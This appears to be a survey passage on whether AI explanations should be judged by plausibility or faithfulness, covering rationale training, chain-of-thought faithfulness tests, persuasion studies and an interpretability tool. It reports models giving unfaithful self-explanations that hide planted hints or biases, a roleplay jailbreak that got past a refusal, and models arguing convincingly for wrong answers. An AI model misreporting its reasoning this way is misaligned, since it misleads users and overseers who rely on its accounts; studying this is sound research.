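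### Improving the model or improving the explainer

A higher plausibility score can mean that the model has improved or only that its explanations have. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* distinguishes these cases by what the training changes. If the explainer is a fixed formula, the score can rise only if the model changes, for instance if a husky classifier starts using the animal instead of the snow. Such a model has learned to use reasons people recognise, and it may make fewer mistakes. If only the explainer changes, as in the comparison of heat-map methods, the model makes the same mistakes as before. The paper compares an explainer to a telescope, which has no influence on the stars. Training that changes both the model and the explainer can mix the two effects.

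UNIREX trains both the model and the highlighter, but in the version with separate networks, the plausibility loss trains only the highlighter. By default, the highlighter reads the text and not the model's answer, so it would mark the same words whichever answer the model gave. Its highlights explain the answer only to the extent that the faithfulness losses have made the model rely on the highlighted words. The plausibility-only version lacks those losses. Its highlights still had some comprehensiveness on SST, probably because words like "bad" matter to any competent classifier of film reviews.

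Training a model to rely on certain words does not make those words good reasons for its predictions. Chan and colleagues also trained task models on SST to rely on highlights chosen in advance: the words people had marked in one test, the words people had not marked in another, and a random selection in a third.

| Words the model learned to rely on | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
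|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 0.232 | 0.249 | 93.8% |
| Not marked by people | 0.242 | 0.357 | 93.5% |
| Random | 0.171 | 0.327 | 94.1% |

The human-marked words supported the answer better on their own. But measured by comprehensiveness, the model came to depend just as much on the words people had ignored, and its accuracy hardly changed. A good faithfulness score after this kind of training shows that the highlight matches the model's behavior, but it doesn't show that the model works more sensibly than before.

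A better test of the model is whether it copes with cases where a shortcut fails. REFER was tested on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that use shortcuts, such as assuming one sentence follows from another because it repeats the same words. Accuracy was 67.1% without the explanation losses and 66.1% with them. On MNLI, a more varied set of sentence pairs, it fell from 74.7% to 74.1%. The highlights became more faithful by one measure, with sufficiency on HANS improving from 0.305 to 0.071 (lower is better), but the model was no better at avoiding the shortcuts.

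Human rationales may still improve a model, but these experiments show that more humanlike highlights are not evidence of improvement. Developers therefore have to check for it directly, with new or deliberately difficult cases.

### What a humanlike highlight can leave out

The main objection to training highlights on human rationales is that the highlighted words may not be the ones that determined the model's decision. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a selector reaches a negative verdict because of the word "Iran" but highlights "disappointed".

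The predictor learns to treat "disappointed" as meaning "negative", even though the word is an unreliable clue. Suppose that 100 reviews contain the word, and that 40 of them are positive because they say things like "not disappointed". If the selector highlights the word only after other words have led it to classify a review as negative, the predictor rarely receives "disappointed" from a positive review. The highlight therefore appears to be a sufficient reason for the prediction.

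UNIREX's task model reads the whole review, so it does not depend on a selector in this way. If the model relied on "Iran" alone, deleting "disappointed" would not change its output, and the comprehensiveness loss would be high. Training would then push the model to use "disappointed", but would not necessarily stop it from using "Iran" too.

A hypothetical model adds up points for a negative verdict: 2 for "Iran", 2 for "disappointed" and −2.5 for "interesting". The logistic function turns the total into a probability, and a total of zero gives 0.50.

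| Input | Points | Probability of a negative verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Without "disappointed" | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Only "disappointed" | 2 | 0.88 |
| "Hawaii" instead of "Iran" | −0.5 | 0.38 |

The highlight "disappointed" has a comprehensiveness of 0.44 and a sufficiency of −0.06, both better than UNIREX's averages on SST. It also matches what a person would mark. But replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" reverses the model's prediction. Neither faithfulness measure detects this, because neither tests the effect of changing only "Iran". The plausibility loss makes the problem worse, since it penalises the highlighter for marking "Iran".

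A developer who suspected that the model was prejudiced against certain countries could find the problem by swapping the names, but the highlight would give no reason to suspect it. Joint training is therefore least reliable when a model uses a reason that nobody would admit to, which is when people most need an explanation.

### Training language models to explain themselves faithfully

More recent work trains language models to give faithful self-explanations. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) constructed "pseudo-faithful" explanations, designed to be more likely than the model's own to pass faithfulness tests, and used them as training examples. Two papers from 2026 reward a model when its explanation fits how its answers change.

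In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) turn the word-insertion test of faithfulness into a reward. They insert a word or a user's opinion into a question. In one example, Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. Inserting "secretly" before "stayed late" might change the model's answer to say that Jordan wants to take the credit. The model gets a reward of 1 if its explanation mentions an insertion that changed its answer or omits one that did not, and 0 otherwise.

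Training two models with 8 billion weights each raised the correlation between whether inserted text changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned that text from near zero to as much as 0.66. A model would reach 0.66 if it mentioned the inserted text in 41 of 50 cases where the text had changed its answer and in 8 of 50 where it had not. The improvement carried over to new datasets but mostly not to a different kind of insertion. After training on random words, one model reached only 0.18 on users' opinions, and the other showed no such transfer.

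In another experiment, the researchers trained the models to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became much better at this, but they still did not mention the insertion's influence when they explained their answers.

Cheah and colleagues did not measure plausibility or whether people preferred the new explanations. They found that the explanations became shorter, especially when the model mentioned no influence, and they warn that the shorter explanations may leave out context that human overseers need. Their test also counts any appearance of the inserted word as a mention, so an explanation that named "secretly" only to deny that it mattered would pass.

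In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) use simulatability as the reward. They add a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer. A second language model, the simulator, reads the first model's chain of thought and answer, and predicts what the first model would have answered without the cue. The chain of thought counts as faithful if the prediction is right. If the prediction is wrong, the first model has up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning to state the cue's influence. Training then makes the successful texts more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely.

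Their score for cues combines the share of influenced answers that the simulator catches with the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears:

score = √(share caught × share cleared)

Training raised this score by about 35 points out of 100. For example, a simulator would improve by that much if it went from catching 25% and clearing 96% to catching 80% and clearing 88%. But on more varied changes to the question, such as asking for the least instead of the most, the simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points. The improvement also did not extend to cues against an answer instead of for one. The two scores measure different things, but the gap suggests that the models mainly learned to report a particular kind of influence and learned much less about explaining their reasoning in general.

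The reward depends on a language model's predictions, not on people's opinions. A chain of thought is therefore not rewarded for sounding good, and it must contain information about the behaviour of the model being explained. However, a language model may be able to use text that people would find hard to follow, so a higher score does not show that people can understand the reasoning.

Hase and Potts want to change only what the model reports, so after training it may defer to the professor as much as before, as long as it says so. UNIREX does nearly the reverse, giving the model a humanlike explanation and then training it to behave accordingly. An admission that the answer came from the professor may persuade a user less than a textbook argument would, but it is more useful for deciding whether to trust the answer.

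Changing only a model's explanations is hard because the same weights also produce its answers. Hase and Potts try to keep the answers stable by including some of the model's earlier responses in its training. Cheah and colleagues did not measure how far the answers shifted. Before training, they recorded which insertions were influential, and they did not update this record. They acknowledge that part of the rise in their faithfulness score may therefore have come from the models' answers changing to match the record.

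## Why language models explain themselves plausibly, and how faithfully they do it

The usual way of training language models rewards plausible explanations, even if the developers do not intend this, and that is largely why the dispute over plausibility returned after 2023. Rewards for faithful self-explanation are still experimental. Systems that explained themselves in prose used to need human-written explanations to imitate, but a chatbot can now produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer on request.

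### What the training rewards

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, trace the fluency of models' explanations to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to continue human writing from trillions of words and word fragments, so when asked for a reason, it tends to write what a person would have written. In the second, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's responses, and training makes the kind they approve of more likely. They see the answer and the explanation but not the computation behind them, so they can reward an explanation for being clear and sensible but not for being faithful. Agarwal and colleagues call this "effectively equivalent to optimizing for plausibility".

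Herrewijnen and colleagues add that language models tend to agree with their users and flatter them. Users may accept an explanation more readily if it fits what they already believe.

This account shows how explanations could drift away from the computation without anyone noticing, but it does not show that they have. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that human feedback may work against faithfulness, but they did not measure its effect. A model could also describe its reasoning correctly because it reasons much as people do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested versions of the open model Olmo 3 from different points in its training. Their results indicate that explanations may instead become more faithful during the stages that follow the initial training on text.

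Agarwal and colleagues show real responses from GPT-3.5 in which an explanation was a poor guide to the model's behaviour. The model refused to explain how to make napalm, and named "produce" and "napalm" as the important words in the request. When the user asked it to play a late grandmother who had worked in a napalm factory, it complied, although the new request contained both words. "Napalm" may still have contributed to the first refusal, but anyone who took the explanation at face value would have expected the model to refuse again.

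### Planted hints and shortened reasoning

Most tests of self-explanations change some of the text that the model reads and look at what happens to the answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) biased the prompts for multiple-choice questions, for example by making the first option the right answer in every worked example. Such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks, and the models' explanations justified the wrong answers without mentioning the bias.

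Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible. When option B meant "plausible", the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the options were swapped so that B meant "implausible", it chose B again but explained that midfielders like Silva do not usually take throw-ins. Either explanation might convince someone who saw only that one.

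Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the model's reasoning instead of the question. They cut a chain of thought short or inserted a mistake, then had the model answer from the altered text. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not need the part that was cut or changed, and may have settled on its answer before writing that part. They scored this by plotting how often the answer matched the original against the share of the reasoning the model had seen, and measuring the area above the curve. A larger area means that the model depends more on the text. If the answers match in 70% of cases with no reasoning, 90% with half of it and 100% with all of it, the area is 0.125. With 30%, 60% and 100%, it is 0.375.

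Models' dependence on their written reasoning varied widely between tasks, and larger models generally depended on it less. However, dependence is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. A large model can add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, so removing its written reasoning would not change its answer, whether or not that reasoning correctly described how the model did the addition.

Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and measured how often a model mentioned the hint when it had used it to reach its answer. The average was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

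These experiments detect influences that an explanation leaves out, but they work only if the model follows the planted hint. Mayne and colleagues note that newer models do so less often, which leaves researchers fewer cases to examine. They also quote Anthropic's acknowledgement, at the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Rewarding reasoning text for how it looks can also make it less revealing, because a model may learn to omit the passages that lower its reward while keeping the behaviour behind them.

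### How well people understand reasoning text

Readers can also misunderstand a chain of thought that omits nothing. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a chain of thought influenced a later one. They used 30 reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote for 15 school maths problems. To find the true influences, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate the later sentence with randomness switched off. If the new sentence had a very different meaning, the deleted one counted as an influence.

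Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 questions of this kind and could earn a bonus for a good score. Each question offered four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the marked sentence. As a hint, participants also saw how the marked sentence would have begun without the influential one.

On average, participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. The best participant scored 48%. People who took longer over a question did no better, and neither did those with a technical background or more experience of AI. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but the most popular choice on those questions was right only 40% of the time.

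One problem shows why the task is so hard. The model has to calculate the total distance James runs if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Most people would probably pick the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres. The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model begins the next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting the restatement makes no such difference, presumably because the model can still read the distance in the problem.

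The experiment shows that people are bad at telling which sentences influence what the model writes. It is weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model got its answer. A reader could correctly believe that the model multiplied 3, 3 and 60 and still get the question about James wrong. Participants were also right much more often about DeepSeek-R1's texts (38% of the time) than about Qwen-3's (21%, which is worse than guessing). School maths is easy to follow, but it may be an unusual subject for this test because so much of the reasoning text only repeats the problem.

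### Reasoning text as stored state

To explain the mismatch, *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues that reasoning text is the model's working memory, which happens to look like an account of its thinking. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it processes all the text so far, and only the text carries new information forward to the next step.

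Their analogy is a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. They would write down intermediate results but not every calculation they made in their head, and they might use abbreviations only they understand. Someone who read the board later could easily misunderstand how they had solved the problem.

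The paper makes the point more exactly with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones:

42 = 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1

A program that writes out the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 needs the first five numbers to calculate 42, but those numbers don't explain how it did so, because they leave out the multiplications and additions. Another program could calculate two numbers at a time and write down only the second. A third could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Its notes would begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and it would still give the right answer, but a reader would misread them.

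The argument shows a gap in tests like those of Lanham and colleagues. If deleting or altering the text changes the answer, the model needed the text, but the text may still be an incomplete or coded record of what the model did. The argument also fits the position of Barez and colleagues, who consider chains of thought useful but don't accept them as explanations without further checks.

However, the examples show only that reasoning text can be unfaithful, and the program that adds 10 to everything is hypothetical. Better evidence comes from experiments cited in the paper, in which models trained to write irrelevant reasoning text still answered accurately. Those models had special training, though. An ordinary model learns its vocabulary from human writing, and there is no obvious reason its words would lose their usual meanings.

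Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, provide evidence that much of the meaning of reasoning text is shared, at least among models. They took one model's reasoning text, removed any statement of the answer, and gave it to other models in place of their own reasoning. On a test that involves calculating medical values from patient notes, the models' answers matched 25% of the time with no reasoning text and up to 66% of the time with the shared text. Text that was meaningful only to the model that wrote it could not have had this effect, although the models may have learned similar habits from similar data.

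The models also agreed more often on wrong answers. In one experiment, after a small DeepSeek model was trained further, agreement among the models that read its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, while their average accuracy stayed at about 30%. Further training of a small Llama model raised both agreement and accuracy. Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare rated some of the texts. They tended to prefer the ones that produced more agreement between models, and their ratings tracked agreement more closely than accuracy. This is weak evidence, because the comparison covered only four sources of reasoning text, but it suggests that the same texts may persuade both people and models, whether or not they lead to the right answer.

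### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Si, Goyal and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2023) that people who used a model's explanations to check claims relied on them too much when the explanations were wrong. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), people said how convinced they were of wrong answers to common-sense questions before and after reading an explanation. Explanations from three commercial models made them significantly more convinced.

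Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured such effects in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. They took 100 common-sense questions, half of them about social situations, and one right and one wrong answer to each. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against every answer. The researchers then collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and compared them with ratings from an earlier study that showed raters no arguments.

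| Arguments shown | Social questions: right answers | Social questions: wrong answers | General questions: right answers | General questions: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Supporting arguments raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point. They also lowered the ratings of right answers, perhaps because readers wondered why anybody would argue for something so obvious. The gap between right and wrong answers to general questions therefore shrank from 1.94 points to 1.05. Arguments on both sides left a gap of 1.46, which was better than a one-sided case but worse than no argument. The participants hardly needed help with common-sense questions, so the arguments could do little to improve their judgments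 and could easily mislead them.

The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so some of the change may be due to differences between the two groups of raters. For social questions, the shift in ratings after supporting arguments was not quite statistically significant. The comparison between arguments for and against an answer is more reliable because those ratings came from the same study. In that comparison, ratings of correct answers differed by 1.12 points on social questions and 0.63 on general ones.

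*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested explanations that were meant to persuade. Each of 205 people saw 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation written by the language model Llama 3.3. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on. In about 65% of cases, they named the explanation.

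When they did, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 against 4.59), and the difference was not statistically significant. Across all the questions, they rated right answers about 0.37 points higher. The first difference is smaller partly because people who recognised an error from their own knowledge would have named that knowledge as their reason. Participants who relied on their own knowledge rated their trust in wrong answers at 4.47 and in right ones at 5.76.

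Explanations were most persuasive where answers were hardest to check. On easy questions, participants trusted right answers much more than wrong ones (4.98 against 3.69), but on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more. They also trusted wrong answers more than right ones in biology and medicine (5.10 against 4.76), but much less in mathematics and logic (3.95 against 4.98). The most convincing explanations cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone. Flattery and emotional language were generally less convincing.

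The experiment had no condition without explanations, so it cannot show how much the explanations added to people's trust. It also measured trust, not whether people would have acted on the answers. More importantly, neither Fan and colleagues nor Palta and colleagues tested ordinary self-explanations, because they told a model which answer to defend. A model that explains its own mistake might write something less polished, or the mistake itself might be hard to notice. These studies show what models can do when asked to argue for a wrong answer, which a company with something to hide could ask them to do.

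*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses a measure that counts misplaced trust directly:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

False trust is the share of answers a user judges correct that are actually wrong. If a user judges 60 answers correct and 15 of them are wrong, false trust is 25%. In this user study, people who saw reasoning text or explanations judged more answers correct. False trust was very high when the explanation gave only the case for an answer, and lowest when it gave the case for and against. Palta and colleagues also found that two-sided arguments do less damage than one-sided ones.

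People do not necessarily learn to resist AI assistants that are consistently wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that assistants could shift people's confidence by as much as 48 percentage points, whereas typical studies of persuasion by AI find effects of about 5 to 15 points. The study asked factual questions, and people may defer to an AI more on these than on political issues. Participants also earned nothing extra for being right, so they may have been less careful than they would be with a decision that affected them.

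### Explanations that help predict the model

The strongest evidence for self-explanations comes from Mayne and colleagues. Like Hase and Potts, they judge an explanation by how well it lets an observer predict the model's behaviour, in this case on similar inputs. Suppose a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. An observer sees the patient's details, the model's answer and a second patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. The observer predicts the model's answer for the second patient, once with the explanation and once without.

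The score, called normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 75% to 83%, the gain is 32%, because accuracy rose by 8 of a possible 25 percentage points. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made predictions worse.

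They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Five other language models acted as observers. Most of the second cases were real records from existing datasets, which helps answer the objection that artificial changes can confuse a model. Every model's explanations helped the observers on average, with gains from 11% to 37%. The results were similar when the observers read the models' chains of thought instead of their explanations to users.

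The gain does not reach 100% partly because the models are inconsistent. Mayne and colleagues ran two of them repeatedly and estimated how well an observer could do by always predicting the model's most common answer. The measured gain was 36% against an estimated limit of 78% for Qwen-3 with 32 billion weights, and 35% against 91% for a version of Gemma 3. Inconsistency therefore explains less than half of the shortfall, and the explanations still leave out much that would help an observer predict the models' answers.

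A plausible explanation might help an observer even if it contained nothing specific to the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain with the model's own explanations | Gain with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
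| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In all five families, models explained themselves better than other models explained them, even when the other model was stronger. This counts against Sarkar's argument, which Herrewijnen and colleagues repeat, that a language model has no access to the process behind its answers. Some of the advantage could come from a model's access to its own reasoning text, but the Gemma models, which don't write any, also had the advantage.

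However, the advantage is small, because another model's explanation produced around nine tenths of the gain. Most of the predictive value therefore came from reasons a different model could give after seeing only the case and the answer. Those reasons may still be faithful, since models that give the same answer may well weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways. But a high gain alone does not show that the explanation drew on information about the model's own workings.

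Averages also hide some serious failures. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers make the wrong prediction after reading it. The term usually means a plausible explanation of a wrong answer, but here the model's answer may be right. This happened in about 7% of cases for the leading models (6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 7.8% for Gemini 3 Pro), and in 13% and 15% for two very small ones.

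In one of GPT-5.2's failures, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the men and the women. The principle still required the car to continue, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Many people would consider the stated principle respectable, but the choice that contradicts it looks very much like a preference about whose lives to save. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation of the same dilemma.

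Explanations of such dilemmas were the least useful, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. But the failures on other tasks did not generally look like attempts to hide prejudice. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two people differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex, race or age had little effect. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggled to describe how they used the relevant details.

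The results come mainly from yes-or-no decisions about short lists of facts, and the observers were language models. People may benefit less from the same explanations. In an earlier study, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2024), Chen, Zhong and colleagues found that self-explanations often led people to predict the wrong behaviour. But the study did not measure how well people predicted without explanations, and some might have done even worse. The models that Mayne and colleagues tested also had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons, so the gain may not carry over to a model that has learned to hide something.

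### Putting internal states into words

Anthropic's tool for describing a model's internal states in English works directly from those states, unlike a self-explanation. But its training rewards any description from which another copy of the model can reconstruct the state, whether or not the description is true, so the tool may still share the weakness of self-explanations.

In an October 2026 critique, Šekrst and Geld point out that the descriptions are readable for reasons that have little to do with the reconstruction. Before the main training, Anthropic's researchers taught the tool to imitate Claude's summaries of the text the model had just read. During the main training, they penalised it for moving too far from that style. Without these measures, it might have learned to write gibberish that only the other copy could decode. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that accurate reconstruction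 does not require a description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the state.

For three Claude models, the reconstructions recovered about 60–80% of the variation between states. This percentage measures how closely the reconstructed numbers match the originals, not how many of the statements in a description are true. Each version of the tool also reads only one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, so it misses anything the model represents only in other layers.

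Anthropic supported its main findings with other methods. When Claude was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the tool's description had the line ending in "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", reconstructed a state from each version of the description, and used the difference between the two states to alter the model's state. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. This is much better evidence than a good reconstruction because it shows that the state affects which word the model writes.

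Such a test can confirm that a state matters without confirming that the description of it is correct. The tool also produced reports that Claude believed it was being tested. These became less common when researchers made the prompts more realistic, as one would expect if the reports were correct. But Šekrst and Geld note that the same change would have occurred if the state only tracked artificial wording or the typical layout of a test question.

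They worry that readers will overlook this uncertainty, because Anthropic announced the tool as a way of "turning Claude's thoughts into text". A regulator might then accept a description as a true report of the model's thoughts, or treat the lack of suspicious descriptions as proof that nothing is wrong.

The descriptions can still be useful leads. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English speakers in another language, and the tool's descriptions suggested that the model believed the user was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples with translated prompts but untranslated responses. They could confirm the fault by reading the examples, whether or not the model really held that belief.

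## Proposals to choose the criterion by the use

Anthropic's researchers could check their tool's hint about Russian users against the training data. Doctors and pupils rarely have anything comparable to check an explanation against, and they want different things from it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore argue that developers should decide how faithful and how plausible an explanation must be based on who will use it and for what.

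### Faithfulness for doctors, plausibility for pupils

Agarwal and colleagues place applications on a scale. They put faithfulness first at one end, in healthcare, finance and law, where mistakes do serious harm. At the other end, in storytelling, other creative work and education, they want explanations that "convince and appeal to users".

In their medical example, a language model fine-tuned on old medical records predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation cites the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level. This fits what the physician knows, so the physician accepts the prediction without looking further. But the prediction really depends on the number of days since the patient's last visit, or on the weekday of the appointment.

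A clue like this can work well enough that nobody notices the model is using it. Suppose a hospital holds its epilepsy clinic on Tuesdays. Of its 1,000 patients, 100 have epilepsy, and 80 of those have Tuesday appointments, as do 180 of the other 900. A model that flags everyone with a Tuesday appointment flags 260 people, of whom 80 (31%) have epilepsy, about three times the rate among all patients. At another hospital without such a clinic, 20 of the 100 patients with epilepsy and 180 of the other 900 come on Tuesdays. The model flags 200 people there, and its warnings are worthless because only 20 of them (10%) have epilepsy, the same rate as among all patients. A doctor who knew that the model used the weekday could have predicted this, but one who had read an explanation citing blood counts would expect the model to work equally well in both hospitals.

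Agarwal and colleagues conclude that doctors need the faithful explanation, even if it looks absurd, so they can check whether the model's reasons make medical sense. But doctors may miss the problem even with a faithful explanation. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. A sentence naming the weekday would probably be harder to overlook than a picture.

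In the example from teaching, a pupil asks for the value of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. A faithful explanation would describe how the model arrived at 120, but the model may have memorised the answer, and saying so would teach the pupil nothing about factorials. Agarwal and colleagues prefer the plausible explanation, 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, because it shows the pupil how to work out the answer.

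### What the pupil's explanation is about

The pupil is better off with the multiplication because it explains the mathematics, not because it is plausible. It doesn't explain the model unless it is also presented as how the model found the answer. The multiplication is a justification, so a teacher should judge it by whether it is correct.

The difference matters when the correct explanation is the less convincing one. A pupil who asks for 0! might read that the answer is 0 because there is nothing to multiply. This is easy to follow, and many pupils would believe it, but the answer is 1. Each factorial is its number times the factorial before it, as in 5! = 5 × 4!. By the same rule, 1! = 1 × 0!, and since 1! is 1, 0! must be 1 too. A developer who chose explanations for their plausibility could easily pick the wrong one. Agarwal and colleagues say implausible explanations are bad for learners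 because learners struggle to comprehend them, which is an argument for intelligibility.

Sorting applications by field also hides that people in every field ask both kinds of question. A pupil whose essay was marked by a model may want to know what lowered the grade. A convincing list of weaknesses that had no effect on the grade would mislead the pupil, just as the blood counts mislead the physician. But a doctor who asks a chatbot how two drugs interact wants correct pharmacology and cares little how the model retrieved it. The question therefore determines what needs checking, while the stakes affect how much checking is worthwhile.

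*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) describes a study of tools that write code, in which users mainly wanted explanations that would help them write better prompts. An overview of what the model can do, or advice on changing the prompt, seemed more useful to them than the reasons for a particular output.

### Whether a false account of the model is ever acceptable

If a justification for an answer can teach people what they need, there is much less reason to accept a false account of how the model reached it. A pupil could learn to add from Claude's false claim that it carried the 1, but would learn just as much from the true statement "you can add these numbers by carrying the 1".

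Entertainment seems a better candidate for a use where explanations need only be plausible. A detective in an interactive story might say that a muddy boot gave the murderer away, although the model chose the murderer at random. The player takes this as part of the story, so it is not a false account of the model. But a player who stops to ask why the system refused a request wants a true answer.

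Simplified explanations are a harder case, since they are never completely accurate. Liao and Vaughan sensibly require an explanation, at a minimum, to reflect the model's workings fairly closely, make sense to its reader and serve that reader's goals. They let the required faithfulness vary, so a developer debugging a model may need more than a casual user with little at stake. Agarwal and colleagues cite this minimum but then allow giving up faithfulness for plausibility in some applications. Liao and Vaughan's rule would allow a rougher explanation for the casual user but not an invented one, and it doesn't require an explanation to be convincing.

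Liao and Vaughan reproduce a conversation with an early version of GPT-4 that shows how easily people could confuse a justification with an account of how the model works. The model translated "The doctor is here" into Portuguese with a masculine noun and explained that the default form is usually masculine. It then listed "teacher" among the professions whose default form is feminine. In a new session, it translated "teacher" with a masculine noun and again explained that the default is usually masculine. A student of Portuguese could look up the rule and use it if it is correct, but somebody investigating whether the model has a gender bias could not rely on the explanation, because the model had given the opposite rule for the same word.

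Evans and colleagues propose a standard that would cover such statements. They want AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that current systems should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. The standard depends on whether a statement is true, not on what the system believes, so a model that believed its own false account would still violate it. A model that cannot reliably tell how it arrived at 120 could meet the standard by saying so, or by explaining factorials without mentioning itself.

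The false marks in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment helped users, but a plain warning of likely errors would have worked just as well. It is hard to find a case where a false account of a model achieves something that a true statement or an openly acknowledged simplification could not.

### Explanations to act on

Herrewijnen and colleagues also choose the criterion by the use, but they look at what readers can do with an explanation. In a July 2026 opinion paper, they describe self-explanations as highly plausible and "questionably faithful", yet potentially very actionable. They suggest three uses. A language model could put a faithful technical explanation into plain words for people without technical training. It could give a person arguments to weigh, for example by setting out the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leaving the decision to the doctor.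 Several models could also argue for different views, so that a group considers more possibilities before it decides.

These proposals seem to conflict with another of their claims, that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". They say that the benefits of actionable explanations depend on faithfulness, but they also want readers to stop treating self-explanations as faithful accounts and view them as arguments. If these explanations may be unfaithful, it is not obvious how anyone could safely act on them.

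Distinguishing between justifying an answer and describing how the model reached it removes most of the conflict. "This patient's blood count is abnormal, and that raises the risk of epilepsy" is an argument about the patient. A doctor can check it against the laboratory report and the medical literature and, if they support it, act on it even if the model never used the blood count. "I predicted epilepsy because of the blood count" is a claim about the model. A doctor who relies on that claim when deciding whether to trust the next prediction needs it to be faithful. The warning about unfaithful explanations should apply only to claims about the model.

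If the system also shows its prediction, the doctor may still treat it as a second expert's reading of the same blood test, when it is based on the appointment calendar. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that models give only arguments and no final decision, which would prevent this mistake.

They also want self-explanations to help people audit, debug and contest decisions that models make with little human supervision. Arguments are a poor substitute for faithfulness for these purposes. An engineer cannot repair the epilepsy model by studying a good medical argument for its prediction. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that self-explanations alone are insufficient when a fully autonomous system makes high-stakes decisions.

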